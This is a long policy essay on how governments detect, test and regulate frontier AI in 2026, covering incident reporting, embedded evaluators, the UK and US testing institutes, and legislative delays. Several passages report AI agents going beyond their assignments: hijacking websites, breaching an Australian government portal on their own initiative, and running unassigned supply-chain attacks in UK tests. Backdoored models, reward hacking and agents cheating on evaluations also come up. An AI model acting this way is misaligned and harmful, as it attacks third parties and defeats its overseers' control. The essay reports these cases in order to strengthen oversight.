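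Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. The table therefore probably makes detection look better than it is, because it can include only incidents that somebody found. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations around the world and was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of old data. Its review of past testing goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site. A government would have needed the companies' records to do either search.

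The press sometimes reports incidents before companies disclose them. Mission Local noted that in September, Reuters tied OpenAI to a May incident the company hadn't disclosed, in which agents had hijacked a German website. SB 53 didn't cover that incident, or the ones at Anthropic and Meta.

### Nine days inside the Australian government

OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 a.m., using an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a routine daily check. After the weekend, on September 15, the agency confirmed the flaw, rated its impact as low, told Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline.

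The minister's advisers heard about the Medicare breach on September 17. The next morning, one of her staff read in the news that OpenAI had disclosed six incidents and had set itself deadlines of six or twelve business days to publish such cases. The staffer suggested checking whether the Medicare breach was one of the six. Services Australia's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the government's agreement.

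Australia's AI Safety Institute opened in early 2026, but nobody had called it by September 19, when the minister's office suggested bringing it in, "as we will get asked when they were advised." The prime minister's office learned of the breach the same day, and the public found out on September 24.

None of these people behaved unreasonably. They treated the email as a report of a software flaw and fixed the flaw. A foreign company's AI had attacked a government website on its own initiative, which was more unusual, but the officials whose job was to understand AI didn't find out for nine days. A law that makes companies report incidents would need to specify who receives the report, and that office would need to know whom to alert immediately.

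### Demanding answers

Once an incident is public, officials can ask for more information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail." The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has opened an industry-wide probe of AI developers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

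An Australian Senate inquiry into AI sent written requests to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days after the Medicare breach became public. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) describes the inquiry as one of several state and federal probes. Altman declined to attend the separate hearing on October 6 and sent Kwon instead. The hearing still produced an apology, an account of the delay and OpenAI's support for mandatory reporting, which the government was already considering.

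These inquiries can reveal a good deal about past events, especially if they lead to subpoenas. They are much less useful for spotting the next problem, because officials can't ask about an event until they know it happened. Bonta's investigation and the Australian hearing both followed disclosures by the company under scrutiny. If companies are reliably investigated when they disclose problems but not when they stay silent, they may disclose less, which is one argument for requiring all of them to report.

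### Employees who talk

A whistleblower can tell officials about things the company hasn't reported or hasn't recognized as important. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, and the state can pass their reports on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

The protection may not reassure people who work with outsiders every day. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. That fear could discourage other employees from talking, whoever is right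 about the dismissals. *AI 2027* describes a harsher case, in which OpenBrain pushes out safety sympathizers because they might leak.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators supplied much of the independent evidence about the Hugging Face breach. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

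OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. Redwood Research's version of the report gives the scope as June 26 to July 13, which leaves out the first warnings in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. So they could describe in some detail what the agents did, but a regulator deciding whether OpenAI had been negligent would learn little from their report.

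METR has since said that a full investigation would need the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar behavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, so evaluators come in when a company invites them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

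On September 12, Amodei pledged to let evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly an employee's access, and Altman soon endorsed the idea. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training, talk to the people building it, and notice problems long before release. This access would address the weakness in SB 53's transparency reports, which don't cover models that stay inside the company.

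Anthropic announced its first detailed arrangement on October 15. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices. METR can publicly object to redactions without revealing the redacted text.

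Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators study a narrow question and need permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, though Anthropic can still require redactions.

The terms were better than some evaluators had feared. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI said in October that it was still finalizing contracts with its own assessors.

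Another difficulty is that evaluators can depend on the companies they assess for money and access. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes "a lopsided power dynamic" in a field with no uniform rules. A company can withdraw access from an evaluator that annoys it and can usually find a replacement.

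According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is probably who employs them. A bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can publish a warning, but nothing in the terms Reuters and Clubic describe obliges it to tell a government anything. If METR found something too dangerous to publish, officials might hear about it only with Anthropic's agreement.

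Still, six people with an employee's access will probably learn more in a month than California's emergency office learns from a year of summaries. A government could use that knowledge cheaply by requiring embedded evaluators to report certain findings to a named official and barring companies from dismissing them for it.

### Compared with *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain quickly tells officials about both Agent-2 and its theft. Real companies in 2026 seem slower. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it had already documented. In the scenario's June 2027, when OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is ten times faster than normal, a 29-day delay would cover nearly ten months of progress at the ordinary pace.

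The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. OpenBrain briefs its own government, which can do it favors or shut it down, whereas Australia is a foreign customer of OpenAI. The British government in the story is a closer match, because it has to rely on a loosely worded agreement. The public record also doesn't show what American companies tell the White House in private. Officials in Washington may hear about new abilities early but about embarrassing accidents late. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of what governments learn about accidents than of what they learn about new abilities.

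But they cast doubt on the story's assumption that the company will spot serious trouble early and that the main question is whether it tells the government. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's staff saw the agents misbehaving but didn't recognize how serious it was. Even with good relations with Washington, OpenAI would have had nothing to report about Hugging Face until July 20, because it hadn't yet worked out what its own agents had done.

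## Do government AI institutes have the staff, skill and access to judge frontier models?

An official who received the logs that puzzled OpenAI's staff would need at least as much skill as those staff to interpret them, and would probably have less time.

Many of the government staff who can judge frontier models work in AI institutes, public bodies that test those models. Britain and the United States each have one. The European Union's closest equivalent is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which also enforces the EU's AI Act. The British institute has far more money than the American one, and the AI Office has legal powers that neither institute has.

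### Staff, money and mandates

UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Several of its leaders come from the industry, including its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who used to lead OpenAI's governance team and is now also the prime minister's AI adviser. A worrying test result could therefore reach the prime minister through someone who understands it, whereas no official in *AI 2027* seems able to arrange this.

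The American center has had a much worse year. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" when it was renamed CAISI in 2025. By the end of September 2026, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It also changed leaders repeatedly. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, from November 2026, reports that one director lost the job within days of starting in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the center's parent agency, has also served as its acting director since then.

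| | UK AISI | US center (CAISI, now CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 100 (2025–26) | Six teams, none of them hiring (September 2026) |
| Annual budget | About $80 million, inferred from the US figure (November 2026) | $10 million (November 2026) |
| Director | Interim | No permanent director since July 2026 |
| Testing so far | More than 30 models (2025–26 report) | More than 40 evaluations (May 2026) |
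| Power to make a company submit a model | None | None |

The $80 million figure is based on the Associated Press's estimate that the American budget is about one-eighth of the British one. In October, OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day just to search its old data for incidents, so the center's annual budget would pay for about 20 days of that search.

The center can't easily fix this by hiring. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* limits jobs to US citizens who can work in person, and on September 30 it listed all six teams as "not hiring at this time." A month earlier, UK AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* advertised an open post in London.

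The center's mandate may limit it as much as its budget does. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the center to focus on "demonstrable risks," such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. One of its teams studies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, but the mandate doesn't clearly include checking whether a model has hidden goals. A center that waited for a demonstrable risk might never have started investigating Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. The mandate also includes protecting American technology from "burdensome" foreign regulation, which is an odd role to combine with testing that technology for danger.

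In October 2026, the White House planned to move three of the center's senior officials into its own offices, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might soften or suppress findings that the industry disliked, while others hoped the move would bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen. Testers close to the president can get his attention faster, but the public has more reason to doubt their findings, particularly since the center has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking about the lack of publications in August.

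### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

A skilled tester can still learn little from the wrong kind of access. The main levels are:

- **The public interface.** The tester uses the model as a customer would, with the company's safeguards on. If it does something dangerous, customers can probably get it to do the same. If it refuses, the tester still doesn't know whether it could have done the task.
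- **A version without safeguards.** The tester can measure the model's abilities more directly. This matters because a thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards too. It doesn't show how well the safeguards protect the public, which needs a separate test.
- **Internal records.** Transcripts, training data and interviews with staff can show why a model misbehaved and whether it had done so before. METR wants roughly this for investigations like the one into the Hugging Face breach.
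- **The weights.** The tester can run the model as often as the available computers allow, train it further to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, and examine its internal workings. Even this wouldn't prove that the model was safe, because the weights don't plainly reveal its goals.

American developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This access is good for measuring whether a model can hack or help with a weapon, but much less useful for finding out what the model has already done inside the company. In the Centre for Future Generations' scenario Diplomacy, for example, the company's records might have revealed Nova's backdoors, but a fresh copy of the model on a government computer probably wouldn't have.

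Testers also need enough time and computing power. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 5 percent of attempts, each independent of the others. A tester who tries ten times will see only failures about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10). An attacker who tries a hundred times has a more than 99 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^100). A test with too little time or computing power can therefore make a dangerous model look harmless.

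UK AISI made a similar point in July 2026, warning that developers and policymakers could underestimate a model's cyber abilities if they tested it with too little computing power, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). "The most informative evaluations may be expensive," the institute wrote. That is a problem for CAISI, which has $10 million a year. Its 40 evaluations are impressive for that budget, but the total doesn't measure how thoroughly the center tested each model.

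### What the companies have agreed to

Both institutes depend on voluntary agreements with companies. DSIT says UK AISI has access agreements with the major frontier developers. CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 2024. In May 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements.

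The new agreements cover testing before and after a model's release and allow it in classified facilities. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through a task force that CAISI convenes. NIST's announcement gives no minimum testing period and no right to publish the results. iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* noted that the details later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

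By then, rumors of a stronger measure were circulating in Washington. Anthropic had announced in April that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This alarmed officials who had favored leaving the industry alone, and the White House drafted an executive order on testing models before release. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but postponed the signing that day, saying he didn't want to weaken America's position against China.

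He signed a milder version on June 2. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) carries the official text under the title "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security." Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* and an October analysis, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), explain how it is supposed to work:

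1. A developer volunteers a model for evaluation.
2. Agencies measure its cyber abilities with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it crosses a classified threshold. A model that does is a "covered frontier model."
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners."
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, for example companies that run critical infrastructure. The order doesn't give any criteria for choosing them.

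An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days instead of 30. The final order also says it doesn't authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports. Binding rules would have to come from Congress.

The agencies had 60 days to design the details and finished by the beginning of August, but those details are still secret. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, from September 2026, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. Altman said OpenAI had submitted its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and called the process "productive." Without published standards, outsiders can't tell what Astra had to do to pass or whether it could have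 failed.

The order also covers less than "pre-deployment testing" suggests. Its threshold concerns cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at deceiving its developers might never be covered. The 30-day period comes before a release to partners, so a company that kept a model for its own research would not trigger it. OpenBrain's agreement with Britain in *AI 2027* has the same gap. CAISI has tested some models that remain unreleased, but the company chose to share them.

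The order also puts different officials in charge. It gives the design work to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, and asks them only to consult NIST. The NSA is a sensible choice for judging hacking tools, but its expertise in misalignment is less obvious, and its secrecy makes it harder for academics to spot its mistakes. The order's focus on hacking matches the priorities of the officials in *AI 2027*.

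### What the British tests found

UK AISI has been more open about its results. In 2026, it tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in a later test it did so in 6 of 10.

Small changes in reliability at each step greatly affect how often a model completes a long sequence like this. If every step were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at about 96 percent of steps to finish 30 percent of its attacks, and at about 98 percent to finish 60 percent. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of successful attacks. This may be one reason testers also measure partial progress, since a model that usually fails at step 30 is much closer to succeeding than one that fails at step 3.

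The increase from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the model's real success rate hadn't changed, chance would produce an increase at least this large almost one time in five. The evidence that the model could complete the attack at all is much stronger, but it comes from a simulation, and a real company might have staff who would notice the intruder halfway through.

The institute's September findings on GPT-6 Astra concern behavior closer to misalignment, namely whether a model will attack something nobody asked it to attack. The institute tested a pre-release version in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3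 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

These percentages don't predict how often customers would see such behavior, because customers use Astra with the classifiers on. But it is worrying that the newer model went out of bounds more than four times as often as the older one. The test also shows why access matters, because with the safeguards on, the institute might have seen mainly the effects of the classifiers.

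### Has a finding changed a release?

There is no clear case in 2026 of a government test stopping or even delaying a release. The most prominent restriction was on Mythos, and Anthropic announced it itself. The company first gave the model to roughly 50 organizations, then expanded access to 200 on the day Trump signed his order. The Astra results became public on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model.

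Tests may have had effects that weren't made public. NIST says its agreements lead to "voluntary product improvements," and a company that learns of a flaw in private has good reason to fix it before anyone else finds out. OpenAI may have known about the British findings before it released Astra. If so, outsiders can't tell what it changed in response. A regulator that wanted credit for its tests, or to know whether they were worth the money, would need to record what each company did with the results.

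The US government changed course and issued the June order after Anthropic described what Mythos could do, although CAISI had been testing the company's models under an agreement since 2024. CAISI may well have warned officials privately, but the public sequence of events resembles the one in *AI 2027*.

### Testing Chinese models

CAISI doesn't need permission to test the leading open-weight models. NIST reports that CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. CAISI is also mandated to look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and when the weights are public, its staff can search for as long as they like. They can't do this with a closed American model unless its developer agrees.

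As a result, the public can read that CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, but can learn little more than the total number of assessments of unreleased American models. The center is also supposed to promote American dominance in technical standards, which gives it an interest in how comparisons between American and foreign models turn out. Its results may still be right, but because of that interest, other researchers should be able to repeat the tests. They can do this for an open-weight model if the center publishes its methods.

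Some doubts apply to anyone who tests AI agents, which act over many steps without a person approving each one. Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final answer. An agent asked to book a flight might make a serious mistake along the way and still end up with the right ticket, so the test would record a success. Evaluators would have to read the whole sequence of actions to notice the mistake. For a government, that means asking companies for more records and hiring more people to read them. CAISI's research blog has discussed a related problem, agents that cheat on their evaluations.

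### The EU AI Office

The EU has solved the legal problem, at least on paper. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including its source code. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. British and American testers can't threaten developers with anything similar.

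These powers are useful only if the office knows which questions to ask. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) assesses Europe's preparedness for AGI, which it says could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. It finds that European and national institutions have limited strategic awareness, the ability to monitor frontier AI, which is one of its three tests of preparedness. It also finds that European AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, that Europe hosts only 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and that few of the best researchers work there.

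These weaknesses make it harder for the AI Office to recruit testers. A British official can hire someone who has trained large models at Google DeepMind in London, while the AI Office has fewer such companies nearby. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026, but it is hard for the Commission to hire people who could check that forecast.

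The assessment is limited evidence about the AI Office because it relies on about 300 English-language sources rather than an inspection of the office. It also stopped collecting sources in November 2025, before the Commission could enforce its powers over these models. The assessment, led by researchers at RAND and the Centre for Future Generations, doesn't propose a specific fix. It recommends that the Commission's president order a full report on AGI preparedness, modeled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. That is a modest request given that the researchers think AGI might arrive by 2030, and they aren't sure Europe has the time a report would take.

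### Can outside evaluators replace officials?

If governments can't hire enough specialists, they could pay others to do the testing. The AI Act already lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists proposes something similar for the June order. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch an error.

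The federation proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These already work for the Defense Department and have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so unlike many private evaluators, they don't depend on money from AI developers. They would run the assessments, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation admits that this would add time and cost. The time could be the bigger problem, because a month of access is already short for a thorough test and a second organization would need part of it.

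This seems much better than relying on evaluators whom the companies choose and can drop. In the Associated Press report, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks what government testing is for if companies are supposed to hire their own evaluators. One answer is that somebody has to act on the results without worrying about losing a customer. The American car safety agency crashes cars itself, publishes the data and sets the standards, so a carmaker can't improve its score by changing testers.

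Outside evaluators can therefore do much of the measurement, but the government still needs skilled staff to judge the results. Suppose one laboratory tests a model ten times with little computing power and sees no successful attacks. A second laboratory uses twenty times as much computing power and sees the model succeed in half its attempts. The company sends the first report to the minister and calls the second unrealistic. Someone in the government has to know that tests with more computing power can reveal abilities that smaller tests may miss, and ask how much computing power a real attacker could get.

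That takes far fewer people than running every test, perhaps a few dozen instead of several hundred. But they have to be skilled enough to argue with the company's researchers, and they need to be hired before the reports arrive. The American center had people doing this work in 2026, but with no permanent director and no open positions, it may have trouble replacing the ones who leave.

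## How fast can lawmakers act compared with AI progress?

Britain and the United States would need new legislation to make developers submit their models for testing. The EU has passed such a law, but could not enforce it on frontier models until more than five years after the first draft. California passed a much narrower law in under nine months. As of December 4, 2026, neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament had passed a law on frontier AI.

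| Law | Proposed | Adopted | First duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | In force August 2024 | February 2025 (banned practices), August 2025 (general-purpose models) | August 2026 for general-purpose models |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | None | None |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Attorney general can seek fines from January 2026 |
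| California SB 813 | February 2025 | Not in its first year | None by December 2026 | None |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | Registration from November 2026, most others from January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | By June 2026 | July 2026 | Audits from 2028 | For audits, not before 2028 |
| US federal frontier law | Leading bill July 2026 | Not passed | None | None |
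| UK frontier AI law | Promised July 2024 | No bill | None | None |

### Where the EU's five years went

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021. The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. The Commission's draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add them during negotiations. The act entered into force 39 months after the proposal.

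The next two years were a deliberate grace period. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office then acted fairly quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after the enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

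On November 6, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about the year's safety incidents. OpenAI had publicly admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach 108 days earlier. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had been reporting incidents, but Brussels still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said information requests always come first and investigations are possible. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from later that month that urged the EU to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

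The EU has also postponed the act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus moved their start date from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products like medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. Even this delay took eight months to pass. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* dates the proposal to November 2025, and the law entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline. The postponement doesn't affect the duties on frontier developers, so it is weak evidence that the EU has given up on regulating them.

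### The American states

California was quicker with SB 53 partly because it had already debated most of the issues. Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 1047 would have required outside audits from January 2026. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, so the veto delayed the first state-required audits by about two years. SB 813, which would have private bodies certify developers' safety practices, didn't pass in 2025.

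New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The act takes effect 22 months after its introduction, on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers had to register from November, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

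A long wait before a law takes effect gives companies time to prepare, but also gives opponents time to change the law. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 and then postponed its main duties to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the governor signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The original act's main duties therefore never took effect.

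### Washington and London

The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would require audits and incident reports, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk." Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill on July 23, after a draft appeared in June. It will expire with the current Congress in January 2027 unless it passes first.

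Democrats won both chambers in November, and an exit poll found that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on more than half of voters. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. President Trump could still veto it, and Crowell & Moring call the timing of any new law uncertain.

Much of the federal effort so far has gone into stopping state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The administration has since tried an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed FTC policy statement, but none of these is a statute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)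 reported that the June draft of Trahan and Obernolte's bill would have overridden certain state laws for three years. Trahan's outline of November 19 would instead set a minimum and let states keep stricter laws, so a state could respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress.

Britain promised legislation on the most powerful AI models in the July 2024 King's Speech, the government's annual list of planned bills. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* once described a bill as being drafted. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by October 2026, ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

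A House of Commons committee has since called for an AI safety bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator that could pause dangerous training. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists the ten weaknesses the committee found, including the lack of any legal power to access models. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could build itself without human control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his response, which includes a new cabinet committee, requests for companies to be transparent, and plans for an international agreement, but no frontier AI bill.

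### What the companies ask for

In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and argued that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. In June 2026, it published a plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI wants Congress to copy the requirements shared by SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, add to them, and then override state laws on the same risks. The plan includes annual independent audits, security rules for model weights, and penalties for noncompliance.

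CAISI would have to test the most capable models before release, once it had enough staff and expertise. It could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. The tests would have a legal deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of people or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty.

A deadline is reasonable protection against an agency that stalls, but this one would also benefit companies when the government is too weak to meet it. A center with a $10 million budget and no open positions might miss it often, and Congress could make the tests meaningless by not funding them.

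The plan also became outdated quickly. It would have companies report serious incidents "involving deployed models," but the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach six weeks later was an unreleased prototype. OpenAI did propose periodic outside assessments of internal deployments.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, also wants a single national standard. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

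Some evidence supports the charge that companies shape the rules they have to follow. Changes to the RAISE Act before it was signed cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, its first target. In Europe, the open letter that Uuk describes complains that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

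But companies don't always win. They lost the Senate vote in 2025, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the trade group had asked him to veto it. They seem better at weakening or delaying laws than at preventing them. Because AI changes so quickly, delaying a law can help them nearly as much as a veto.

### Two ways to measure a delay

How much a delay matters depends on how much AI improves in the meantime, and METR's time horizon is one measure of that. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, and the time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length here indicates difficulty, and a model may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

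In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023) at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5 (August 2025) at 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase, or nearly six doublings in 29 months. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Later estimates, including those in UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), put the doubling time at about four months. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview has already reached that level.

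If the horizon doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) during a delay of D months. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and its audits start in 2028, about 18 months later. In that time, the horizon would grow about 23-fold if it doubled every four months (2^4.5), or about 6-fold if it doubled every seven (2^2.57). If a model could do 12-hour tasks when the governor signed the law, its successors could do tasks of about 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) by the first audits at the faster rate, or about 71 hours (less than two working weeks) at the slower rate.

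AI adoption is moving at a very different pace. The share of US firms that use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to Census figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach about 31 percent in another 18 months.

| Delay | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Rise in share of US firms using AI |
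|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (EU duties to enforcement) | 8-fold | 3-fold | 6 points |
| 18 months (SB 315 signing to audits) | 23-fold | 6-fold | 9 points |
| 36 months (proposed override of state laws) | 512-fold | 35-fold | 18 points |

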